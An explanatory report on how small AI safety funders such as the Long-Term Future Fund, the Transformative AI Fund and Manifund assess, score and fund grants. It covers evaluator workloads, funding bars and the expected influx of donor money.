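# Grant evaluation, due diligence and outcome reporting by small AI safety funders

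## Small AI safety funders and how a grant moves through them

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Very large donors supply much of its money. Small funders give between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars at a time, often to one person, such as a researcher who wants six months' pay to finish a project or a student who needs a flight to a conference. A handful of evaluators make the decisions. Most of them have another job, and because the field is small, they may well know the applicant.

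Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has directed more than $8 billion to its various causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the best documented of the small funders, gave just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to Lowe Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). That is less than half of one percent of Coefficient Giving's total.

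A small funder, as this report uses the term, mainly makes grants of tens of thousands of dollars and has very few people to assess them. Other funders can make grants of that size too. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that built a data standard for comparing the results of AI tests. Lundin, who runs the LTFF's successor, argues that many institutional funders do not serve the smallest applicants, although a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. He was raising money when he wrote that, but his claim about institutional funders is plausible because a $25,000 grant can take nearly as long to assess as a much larger one.

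### The main funders

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given sum does the most good. When the LTFF opened to year-round applications in 2021, it considered requests from $1,000 to $500,000 and sometimes more, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. Its evaluators, called fund managers, generally spent three to ten hours a week on the work, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) by Asya Bergal, their former chair. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee.

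Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), has a full-time head and was recruiting a full-time associate when it launched in August 2026. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives its usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000.

Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. Its regranting programme gives experts, called regrantors, individual budgets to spend on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, roughly half the grants were for about $5,000 or less, while five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI.

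| Funder and period | Money | Grant size | Evaluators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | about $9.1M in 263 grants | mean about $35,000 | part-time fund managers | Bergal |
| Manifund regranting, 2025 cycle | $2.0M in 146 grants | $50 to $200,000, mean about $14,000 | 14 regrantors | Manifund |
| TAIF, at launch in August 2026 | seed grant of about $1M | typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | full-time head, associate to follow | Lundin and EA Funds |

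LTFF fund managers launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) in December 2023 and limited it to AI risk. It planned to distribute about $2 million in a single grant round in 2026, according to Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Lightspeed Grants tried to ask applicants only to explain their project and why they were suited to it, and aimed eventually to answer most of them within two weeks, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, and the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund, which focuses on preventing suffering on a very large scale, also make small grants in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is larger and distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It used twelve recommenders in its 2025 round, three of them anonymous, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*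 (2025).

The field is less varied than the list suggests, because some people have worked for more than one funder. An applicant who applies to four funders may have the same evaluator more than once. Caleb Parikh led the LTFF, is managing director of the ARM Fund and advises TAIF. Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has worked on grants for the LTFF, the ARM Fund, Lightspeed Grants and SFF. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF.

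### One application, from form to report

Suppose a researcher asks for $50,000 to live on for six months while she tests a way of detecting deception in language models. This is an ordinary sum. In September 2025, one Manifund regrantor gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research.

The applicant fills in a form, which may be short. One form that funders shared in 2026 had four required parts. The LTFF asked applicants whether it could share their applications with other funders. Someone then reads the application quickly. If it is clearly out of scope or clearly weak, the funder rejects it without a full evaluation, which is called a desk rejection.

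An application that survives screening goes to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who assesses it and writes the case for or against funding it. At the LTFF, the chair made these assignments. A manager has a conflict of interest if a tie to the applicant could bias their judgement, such as having shared a house with the applicant, employed them or invested in their company. Managers with a conflict usually recuse themselves, withdrawing from all or part of the decision.

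The principal investigator now has to judge the grant's counterfactual impact and downside risk as well as the quality of the research. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would happen without it. If the researcher would do the same work on a university salary, the grant adds little. Downside risk is the chance that the project does harm, for example because the published method helps a model's developers hide deception better. The principal investigator also has to consider why the applicant came to this fund. Funders that know the applicant better may already have turned the applicant down, and a fund that accepts projects others have rejected will receive more of them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

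Once the case is written, the fund managers vote, and the application must score above a funding bar that rises when money is short. In practice, by 2023 most LTFF applications were reviewed by only one manager and the chair because, as Bergal explains, there were too many applications for the number of managers.

Small funders may still fund a project that has a low chance of success. Most say they practise hits-based giving, which means they accept that most grants will achieve little because they expect a few very successful ones to justify the rest. A one-in-twenty chance of a result worth 100 units has an expected value of 5, which is better than a certain result worth 4. The arithmetic is sound, but with this approach a funder can learn very little from a run of failures about whether its judgement is good.

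After approving a grant, the fund carries out due diligence before it sends the money. It checks the applicant's record and integrity and whether the grant is lawful. A charity can pay an individual only for work with a charitable purpose, so someone has to establish that the applicant's work has one. An applicant whose project has staff and expenses but no charitable status might also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money for the project. The recipient's location can also prevent payment, and Habryka has found it close to impossible to send money to Russia or India.

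Then she signs an agreement and the fund pays her. In rare cases, the donor who supplied the money later goes bankrupt, and the administrators of the bankruptcy estate may demand the money back from her in what lawyers call a clawback.

Six months later, she reports to the fund on what she did. The fund may or may not report publicly on the grant. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the LTFF recommended went to grants it did not publicly report. Lundin promises quarterly reports from TAIF, with the first due before the end of 2026, and says the totals will include grants that need privacy.

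### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

Few other funders made AI safety grants when the LTFF began in 2017. In its early years it ran three grant rounds a year. When Bergal joined in June 2020, it had five fund managers, including her, and each round drew about 50 applications and paid out about $450,000 on average. She became chair in February 2021 and pushed through a switch from fixed rounds to rolling applications, which she regards as her largest change. She guesses that this brought in good grants that other funders could not reach, because they either kept to deadlines or funded a narrower range of work.

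In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications quadrupled and grants rose nearly eightfold, so the share of applications that succeeded rose from about 16% to about 30%. The average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to about $35,000. The counts don't show whether applicants had improved, the fund had lowered its bar or it had more money to spend. The year to March 2023 accounts for about a quarter of all the money the fund has ever paid out and nearly a third of its more than 820 grants.

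Its legal home changed as well. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Parikh and two executives of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that EA Funds and CEA would leave their shared parent, Effective Ventures, and merge under CEA's name, with a target date of 1 July 2025.

The LTFF closed a year later. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page (2026) dates the announcements of the closure and of TAIF to 11 August 2026, both at 08:58 UTC. The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

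Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives reasons for closing the fund that include the limits of full-time grantmaking and the legal difficulties of unusual grants. He adds that other funders now run high-volume programmes in areas where the LTFF was once nearly the only funder, and that he and his colleagues have other work they consider more valuable. He speaks for himself and says that other managers may disagree with parts of his account.

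About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept $2.8 million to give out themselves, some to people who had already applied and most through the first round of Lightcone Commons. This is a new platform on which several funders share applications and split costs. The other $0.9 million or so went to TAIF as a seed grant, which Lundin rounds up to $1 million. TAIF funds much of the same work as the LTFF, though the LTFF's formal remit covered any work for the long-term future, while TAIF funds biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they relate to AI. Some of the old managers also planned to keep making grants part-time through the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons.

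Parikh chose not to hand over the LTFF's name because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have inherited a reputation it had not earned. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, makes the same distinction. It had relied on its own evaluation of the LTFF, but in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) it declines to apply that evaluation to TAIF and plans a new one in early 2027. If Parikh and Giving What We Can are right, nine years of results are weak evidence of how well the next team will choose grants, even if it keeps the same forms and voting rules.

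### The money that donors expect

The change of team comes just as donors expect far more money. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published an essay in May 2026 that has shaped most of the discussion. According to Lundin's summary, she estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and expects much of the early spending to go towards a safe transition to advanced AI. The Next Web reports that she reached the lower figure by assuming that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, who together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, pay out 10% of that each year.

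The 10% is the weak point in this estimate. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in the two earlier waves of American wealth, the rich gave away about 1% or 1.5% a year. Applied to the same $370 billion, those rates would yield $4 billion to $6 billion, though the comparison is rough because they refer to wealth in general. The contributor thinks Ransohoff's figure could also be far too low.

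Share prices affect the totals about as much. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Before the company went public, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion. At the IPO price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL. UA.News's *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged another $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups tied to effective altruism and AI safety are likely recipients. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may put the money in donor-advised funds, which let donors direct gifts years later.

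Nobody has a good estimate of how much will reach small funders, but a small share would overwhelm them. A thousandth of $37 billion is $37 million, which is more than the LTFF has ever given in total. At the pessimistic payout rates, one percent would be enough.

Evaluators are already short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served as an SFF recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained after a first filter in the 2026 round. Each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if spread evenly. He spent more than that and still felt short of time. He expects the new donors, who are busy and have expertise in other things, to default to safe and familiar recipients or let others with different interests capture their decisions. Lightcone Commons, the alternative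 he recommends, pays its evaluators, including him, 2% of the money they direct. This gives him a stake in the recommendation, though his workload figures do not depend on it.

Lundin and Parikh draw different lessons from the same forecast. Lundin expects a shortage of organisations able to absorb the money, and so thinks a fund should make many small first grants quickly. Parikh doubts that evaluators' hours are the tightest limit and cares more about whether the field notices good ideas that others overlook. If Parikh is right, processing incoming applications faster would help less than Lundin hopes.

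## Who evaluates: part-time practitioners or full-time staff

The LTFF relied on people who worked in AI safety and assessed grants part-time. TAIF instead employs staff whose main job is grantmaking. Both arrangements have drawbacks, but the LTFF's are easier to see because its managers wrote about them at the time.

### Three hours for each application

In a public question thread hosted by LTFF fund manager Linchuan Zhang in September 2023, Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the working hours of around one and a half full-time employees. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that is 2,700 hours a year, or about three hours for each of the 878 applications from the year to March 2023.

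This is a rough average. A clearly weak application takes minutes, which leaves more time for the others, but the three hours also had to cover second readings, correspondence and any fundraising the managers did. Habryka's estimate may also be too high. Bergal says the fund asked managers for at least five hours a week and that they worked less in practice. At five hours a week, 2,700 hours would take about ten managers, or fewer if Parikh, EA Funds' one full-time employee, did much of the reading.

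Habryka guessed that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is roughly 45 to 65 grants per person, compared with about 165 at the LTFF. The figures are imprecise, as he had at first forgotten half the team. Zhang added that Open Philanthropy's grants in this area were probably ten to twenty times larger. The LTFF may therefore have spent more hours per dollar than Open Philanthropy, even though it spent far fewer hours per grant.

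Bergal, the chair, had even less time per application. She assigned the applications, tracked their deadlines and was the only second reader for most of them, while also working at Open Philanthropy. The fund received 878 applications a year, or about 17 a week. If she spent ten hours a week on the fund, the top of the range she reports for managers, she had about 35 minutes for each application.

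Turnover made this worse. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been with the fund, so each departure added hours to her work. She names four permanent managers who joined during her three years there (Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger, Becca Kagan and Zhang), of whom only Zhang remained when she wrote. Two earlier managers, Matt Wage and Helen Toner, had also left, and guest managers served only temporarily. Most of those who left wanted to focus on their other work.

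The managers also talked to each other much less. Bergal describes a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". When Habryka was asked in Zhang's thread which grants caused the most disagreement, he could hardly answer, because the managers had had so little time to discuss any. If only one manager evaluates a project, the fund doesn't benefit from what the others know about it.

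Rolling applications are a poor fit for people with other jobs, because a fund that is always open needs steady hours every week. With fixed rounds, a manager only has to clear a busy fortnight three times a year. Nobody had the authority to demand steady hours, since Bergal did not employ the managers and was short of time herself. The fund's automatic deadline notices did not solve the problem, and Zhang observed that once people ignore one deadline, they find it easier to ignore the next. As a result, applicants faced delays. Bergal wrote in the thread that the fund should go back to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, particularly a full-time chair, within a few months.

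### Why the fund struggled to hire

The obvious remedy was to recruit more managers, but the people the LTFF wanted, especially researchers in technical alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), preferred to do research. Pay was probably not the main obstacle, since the LTFF offered it and only some managers took it. Bergal was not convinced that someone doing good research should also evaluate grants, and she admits this made her a poor recruiter.

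So the fund tried evaluators it was less enthusiastic about, which took up more of Bergal's time instead of saving it. A weaker evaluator would sometimes recommend rejecting a grant that Bergal thought was very good, or miss a fact that made a grant look bad. She could not tell from the evaluator's summary when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. An extra evaluator does not relieve the bottleneck if the chair has to redo the work.

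One suggestion was that the fund could have accepted more mistakes, because if most grants near the funding bar are about equally good, it matters little which ones a junior evaluator picks. Parikh replied that many grants that look marginal to one manager look harmful to another, particularly to the more experienced managers. Bergal was confident that a lower hiring bar would produce worse grants by her own standards, but she did not know how much worse, and she thought some arrangement of this kind might be better than the one she had.

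In SoGive's small 2022 grants programme, junior staff sat in on calls with applicants and wrote notes, more experienced people reviewed the applications, and senior experts mostly advised at key moments. When a junior evaluator wanted to reject an application, a senior one rarely wanted to revive it. This is some evidence that the juniors' rejections were sound, though it is weaker than it looks because the seniors were reading material the juniors had prepared. Parikh also doubted that the method would scale, since he recalled SoGive having 26 applicants and the LTFF about 1,000. The experience with weaker hires had nonetheless made him keener to create junior posts with proper management, and he thought the assistant managers at EA Funds' sister fund for community infrastructure had generally worked out well.

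In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair to set its direction, improve its processes and make its final decisions. The job would start with a three-month trial, and the fund said it would seriously consider part-time candidates. On 21 November the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that it had assessed a first batch of applicants but had not finished hiring. After EA Funds joined CEA, the fund advertised again, in EA Funds' *Head of the Long Term Future Fund*. Parikh was still the fund's lead when it closed.

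Much richer funders have trouble hiring too. In September 2023, according to Bergal, Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving extended a hiring deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The LTFF's awkward part-time roles were therefore not the only reason it failed to hire.

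### The case for practitioners

Parikh thinks good evaluators get their skill mostly from day jobs outside grantmaking. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they have few chances to learn that a favourite theory is wrong. Deep knowledge of any one area usually takes years of prior experience. Without that knowledge, he argues, an evaluator will find it hard to back a promising idea that the rest of the field ignores or looks down on. He adds that full-time grantmakers change their minds slowly, because they have past commitments to the community and must seek out information that a practitioner runs into every week.

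The researcher from the previous section has a method for detecting deception. An evaluator who tried a similar method last month may know within ten minutes that it fails on larger models. A generalist could spend ten hours checking references and reading past papers without learning this, especially if nobody has published the failure. In such a case, total evaluator hours are a bad measure of a fund's capacity.

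*Grantmaking is more like a skill than a path* goes further and claims that nobody can be a good AI safety grantmaker without deeply understanding the alignment problem and current research on it. A fund manager who answered a question in Zhang's thread about the ideal chair was more moderate, saying that grantmakers need not be leading scientists but should be able to follow a technical argument quickly. Otherwise, the manager argued, mediocre scientists or people with no technical training end up setting the research agenda.

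Parikh's point about changing one's mind is harder to accept. Practitioners have commitments too, including a research programme, an employer and perhaps a public position on which approaches are hopeless. Someone who has spent five years on one method may be the best-informed judge of a rival method and also the least willing to fund it.

Parikh concedes that small grants benefit from people with dedicated time to process applications and coordinate with the staff who make the payments. His argument is strongest for a few unusual bets, where one good judgement can be worth more than many competent assessments. But much of a small funder's work is more routine. Deciding whether to give a student $3,000 for a conference does not require deep knowledge of alignment, and the student mainly needs an answer before the conference.

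### What evaluators do when they are short of time

A former LTFF manager and Effective Ventures board member made the most serious criticism of the part-time model in a reply to Bergal's post. The reply described managers as having a fair amount of power but very little time and little training or guidance. They relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. As a result, known applicants were much more likely to get money, and the fund easily missed good candidates from outside effective altruism and the rationalist community.

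This can happen without any favouritism. Suppose two applicants are equally good. The first has worked with a friend of the evaluator, and the friend can send a trustworthy opinion in five minutes. To learn as much about the second, the evaluator would have to read her papers, interview her and find referees, whose standards the evaluator wouldn't know. A careful evaluator with three hours to spend will often end up confident about the first and unsure about the second, and will fund the first.

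New organisations suffer in a similar way. Their applications take longer to assess than a request for one person's salary, because they have larger budgets and often a new theory of how their work will help. The former manager says this pushed the LTFF towards individuals and made it harder to give large grants to ambitious new groups. It also made managers more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant.

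Zhang plays down that last effect, saying that Open Philanthropy's evaluations had little influence on his own view of a project's value. To save time, though, he spent less effort on reputational risks when Open Philanthropy had already funded someone, and he sometimes asked its staff about technical fields such as biosecurity. According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy also employed both Bergal and the chair of the LTFF's sister infrastructure fund, and had been paying EA Funds' entire operations budget. A fund that relies on another funder's judgement when it is busy will tend to repeat that funder's mistakes, which makes its independence less useful.

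The former manager wanted the LTFF to hire people with more time and less expertise, and to support them better. Bergal's weaker hires made more work for her, but they were almost certainly part-time, since EA Funds had only one full-time employee. She had tried less expertise without the extra hours and support that were supposed to make up for it. Her experience is a good reason not to add more weak part-timers, but it is little evidence about how a capable generalist would do working full-time under a manager.

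Some critics would recruit a generalist evaluator from outside the field. They complain that AI safety evaluators have learned grantmaking mostly from one another, while ordinary foundations employ full-time staff who know how to examine budgets, organisation charts and performance targets. Researchers could then give technical advice for a few hours a week. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that foundations generally need staff with more time and the right background. Its example is a shift from buying technology for schools to giving teachers structured lesson materials, which can turn almost no effect into a substantial one.

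Schools can measure what pupils learn, so extra hours of searching turn up evidence, but an AI safety evaluator has much less evidence to find. Defenders of the present system also say that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that suspicion of self-dealing keeps salaries down. The first claim assumes that "qualified" means expert in AI safety, which is the point in dispute. Experienced programme officers in other fields already make grants full-time. They would be of limited help in judging a new alignment method, but could probably assess a young organisation's budget and management better than a busy researcher can.

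### How other funders divide the work

At TAIF, Lundin is a professional grantmaker. He led the AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and an earlier donor group, the Meta Charity Funders, and before that worked on AI in venture capital and finance. Loïc Watine, who has directed EA Funds since January 2026, previously worked on anti-poverty research and policy. The associate they were recruiting at launch was to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking and to know the field well enough to have independent views.

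This team will have only slightly more hours than the LTFF had. If Lundin and the associate each spend 80% of an 1,800-hour year on grants, they will have 2,880 hours between them, against the LTFF's estimated 2,700. That would again allow a little over three hours for each of 878 applications. Full-time staff should be more reliable, need less coordination and get faster with practice. But if TAIF attracts as many applicants as the LTFF did, its staff will face the same temptation to rely on people they know.

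Lundin takes EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund as his model, and attributes its success mainly to Karolina Sarek's move into a full-time role and the team she hired. EA Funds says the fund grew from about $3 million to $10 million in one year under full-time leadership. That is good evidence that a full-time leader can make a fund bigger, but not that its grants got better, which is more important for TAIF's applicants.

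Full-time grantmakers also do work that the LTFF had no time for. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes them writing strategy memos, training colleagues, introducing people who might work together and helping grantees find staff. In a recruitment post, Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers also search for founders, and that much of its success with new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks. The post was written to attract applicants and concerns large new grantees, but it supports the former LTFF manager's view that staff with more time can look beyond the people they know.

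Funders that keep part-time evaluators have mostly limited what they ask of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used six recommenders for a single round in the second half of 2023, and twice as many two years later. It has since added a preliminary evaluation stage so that recommenders do not start with all the applications, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The ARM Fund has kept the LTFF's method of assigning each application to one principal investigator (*Our grantmaking process*), but it planned only one round for 2026.

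Manifund's regrantors don't have to answer everyone and can fund projects whenever they have time. Bergal notes that Gleave became a Manifund regrantor after leaving the LTFF, and suggests that some people prefer this kind of work. She considered a similar system for the LTFF but guessed that it would miss many good grants that came in through the application form. Applicants the regrantors don't know have to get their attention, so this model reduces the evaluator's workload partly by shifting work to the applicant.

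The system described in *Lightcone Commons* is meant to make part-time evaluators more accountable. Evaluators rank projects and say how much funding each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Donors can rank the evaluators in the same way, watch them argue, and bring in their own. This restores some of the discussion that the LTFF lost. Donors who distrust one circle of evaluators can also pay for another, but the system will help outsiders only if donors actually do so.

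### Language models as evaluators

Language models could add many hours of reading at low cost. Neither Lundin's plans for TAIF nor Parikh's account of the LTFF's closure mentions using them to sort or assess applications. *Just Ask the Model* tested a similar use in a neighbouring field, research evaluation. It gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, the rubric and guidelines that human experts use to evaluate research for The Unjournal, and compared its ratings and criticisms with theirs.

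The paper also cites earlier findings that AI reviews covered a narrower range of themes than human ones and focused less on originality. Models tended to bunch their scores together, and a good impression on one criterion raised their scores on others. Bunched scores are little use to a fund that must separate applications just above its bar from those just below, and a review that neglects originality is little use to a funder looking for ideas others have overlooked. Newer models may do better, but a research paper is easier to assess than a plan for work that nobody has done yet.

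Bergal's trouble with weaker evaluators would apply here too, because a summary saves time only if its reader can trust it. A fund could cheaply test a model by running it on a few hundred old applications and counting how often it would have rejected one that the managers funded and later thought successful.

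## Scoring an application and setting the funding bar

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the principal investigator weighed a project's benefits against its drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded the funding bar, according to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The ARM Fund uses the same scale. Its managers read the principal investigator's written assessment before adding their own scores, and the fund expects to set its bar between 2.5 and 3.

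A negative score presumably means a project would do more harm than good. A project can score well above zero and still get no funding, because the same money would do more good elsewhere.

### What goes into a score

The ARM Fund's managers consider seven things:

- the theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how the work would reduce AI risk, although they sometimes accept a vague one
- the applicant's track record, or other signs of ability in someone new to AI safety
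- what extra money would achieve, which may be much less than earlier money achieved
- the chance of a very large success, even if failure is likely
- what funders would learn from the grant
- effects on the field, including its growth and its standards of honesty
- downside risk, especially from work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe

The fund gives no weights for these factors, so each manager decides how much each one counts. The factors can conflict. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the LTFF's grants, includes a $220,000 stipend that Habryka recommended for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner. Habryka disagreed with most of the research directions Turner had chosen in his career, but he thought Turner had done very good work within them, and that some of it had shown Habryka to be partly wrong. He considered the fund's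 grants to Turner among its best in recent years. A manager who cared more about the theory of change could have given the same application a much lower score without making any obvious mistake.

Managers usually scored applications by judgement rather than calculation. In 2023 one of them guessed that the fund made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had estimated cost-effectiveness for whole classes of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and applied rules of thumb to individual cases. A third compared each application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a breakeven grant costs $25,000 and our researcher asks for $50,000 to work on detecting deception, the manager considers whether two breakeven grants would do more good than hers. This avoids putting a number on the value of safety research, but it works only if the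 manager's idea of a breakeven grant stays the same from month to month.

When managers did give numerical estimates, they were rough. Parikh recommended $72,827 for an AI safety workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI company. He doubted Conjecture's leadership and suspected that the company might have held the workshop anyway and would spend the freed money on something less useful. He estimated that these doubts cut the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, but said the factor was not particularly reliable.

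The LTFF's managers scored carefully only when an application was close to the funding bar. They were mostly trying to judge whether it would pass, so they had little reason to work out whether an obvious acceptance deserved a 3.5 or a 4.5. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to which grants the fund expected to be best.

### How the budget sets the bar

A funder with a fixed budget can find its bar by ranking the applications, adding up their costs from the top and stopping when the money runs out. Suppose a fund has $200,000 and five applications:

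| Score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 3.4 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| 3.0 | $50,000 | $190,000 |
| 2.7 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| 2.4 | $30,000 | $260,000 |

The fund can afford the top three applications, so its bar lies between 2.7 and 3.0. With another $30,000 it could also fund the fourth, and the bar would fall below 2.7 without any change in that application.

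In August 2023 Parikh did this with all the applications the LTFF had received in the previous six months. He and Zhang wanted to show donors what their money would buy, so they picked some applications at random from each range of the budget, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional examples. The table below gives one example for each of four budgets. The fund would probably not have made that grant with the budget in the row above.

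| Budget for six months | Bar | Fictional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a year of theoretical research by a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little |
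| $10 million | lower than the fund had ever set it | $2,000 for a PhD student to present a paper that the managers did not think would have much impact |

The cheapest grant ranks last because the bar measures value for money, and even $2,000 is too much if the managers expect almost nothing from the grant. But the descriptions leave out a lot, and Zhang and Parikh warn that an applicant's ability and fit with the project weigh heavily in real decisions, so a reader can't infer from the list that the fund prefers physicists to computer scientists.

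The LTFF's bar was 2.0 until November 2022. It rose to 2.5 when money for the field became scarce, then to 2.9 by August 2023 because the fund itself was short of cash. It peaked around September 2023. The fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), states that by spring 2024 donations had brought the bar back to roughly its early 2023 level of 2.5.

These changes look small on a scale from −5 to +5, but many applications had scores in this range. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the first increase, of half a point, would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers had scored consistently over time. An applicant's chance of funding therefore depends heavily on how generously their principal investigator scores. Most applications had only one other reader to balance a harsh score.

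Zhang describes a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a top university who has some interest in the field and above-average ability, but whose proposal the managers do not find compelling. He thought the median application of this kind was just above the old bar of 2.0 and a little below 2.5, so an applicant funded in October 2022 could have been rejected in December.

A fund that accepts applications all year also has to guess its bar, since it can't rank applications that haven't arrived. The LTFF assumed that the next six months would resemble the last six. In spring 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month, and by 3 July it had about $993,000 in reserve. It put on hold the lowest-scoring 40% or so of the grants above its bar. Bergal expected the fund to make several of these grants after raising more money.

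Saving money in good years would have kept the bar steadier. The LTFF evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. Zhang and Parikh gave several reasons: the managers were not experts on when to spend, large foundations can invest idle money better, and donors had complained about funds paying out slowly. They also thought donors should decide for themselves when the LTFF was the best use of their money. These reasons are reasonable, but the policy meant that the fund could support a weaker project in a good year and reject a stronger one in a bad year.

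*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives neither a scoring scale nor a threshold for TAIF, so its bar is unknown. If TAIF had only its seed grant of about $1 million for six months, and attracted the same applicants as the LTFF did in 2023, it would need a bar above 2.9 on the LTFF's scale. It is raising more money partly to avoid this. When the LTFF closed, it had to spend all its remaining money, which might have meant accepting weaker projects. Parikh explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF could avoid lowering its bar significantly by sending most of its balance to Lightcone Commons, which ranks projects by a different method, the S-process, and some to TAIF.

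### An applicant's chances

The LTFF reported that from January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it did not desk-reject. From May 2023 to March 2024, it accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), or 23.7% of the 672 it did not desk-reject. Stricter screening does not explain the drop, because the share of applications desk-rejected also fell, from about 25% to about 19%.

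The earlier rates are hard to reconcile with the fund's other figures. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the period. The fund paid out 327 grants, about 27% of applications. The published rates may exclude undecided and withdrawn applications. In the later period, the fund paid out 141 grants from 825 applications, or 17%. Applicants' chances clearly fell, but by less than the drop in the published rates.

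Our researcher would probably have been close to the funding bar. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without revealing which it had funded. One was a $60,000 stipend for six months to study deception in language models, for someone who had published at major machine learning venues. A year earlier, the fund's fictional near misses had included $50,000 for nine months of research that involved building lie detectors for language models.

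Such an applicant might succeed by asking for less. If she did the same work for 20% less money, the grant would produce 25% more per dollar. The LTFF fairly regularly made lower offers for this reason, although a cut of that size could make an applicant's other options look better.

Parikh saw no sharp drop in quality at the bar in late 2023, so it is doubtful that careful scoring could separate the applications on either side of it. Evidence from ordinary science funding supports this doubt. Reviewers often disagree about research proposals, especially those near the funding line, according to Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. The foundation introduced a lottery for proposals that were good but not excellent. Heyard and colleagues propose a statistical ranking that accounts for the uncertainty about each proposal,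 with a lottery among those too close to the line to separate reliably.

A small fund could do the same and save its managers many hours on its closest decisions, but it would first need to remove any application that even one manager considered harmful.

### One enthusiast against three mild supporters

An average score can hide strong disagreement. In 2023 or early 2024, the LTFF considered a request from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs about 15 websites and other projects for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers who studied it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar. Supporters noted that the group's work was surprisingly popular. Others worried that it was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who met its weaker ones first would think less of the whole field. The managers voted, and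 the group received $99,330.

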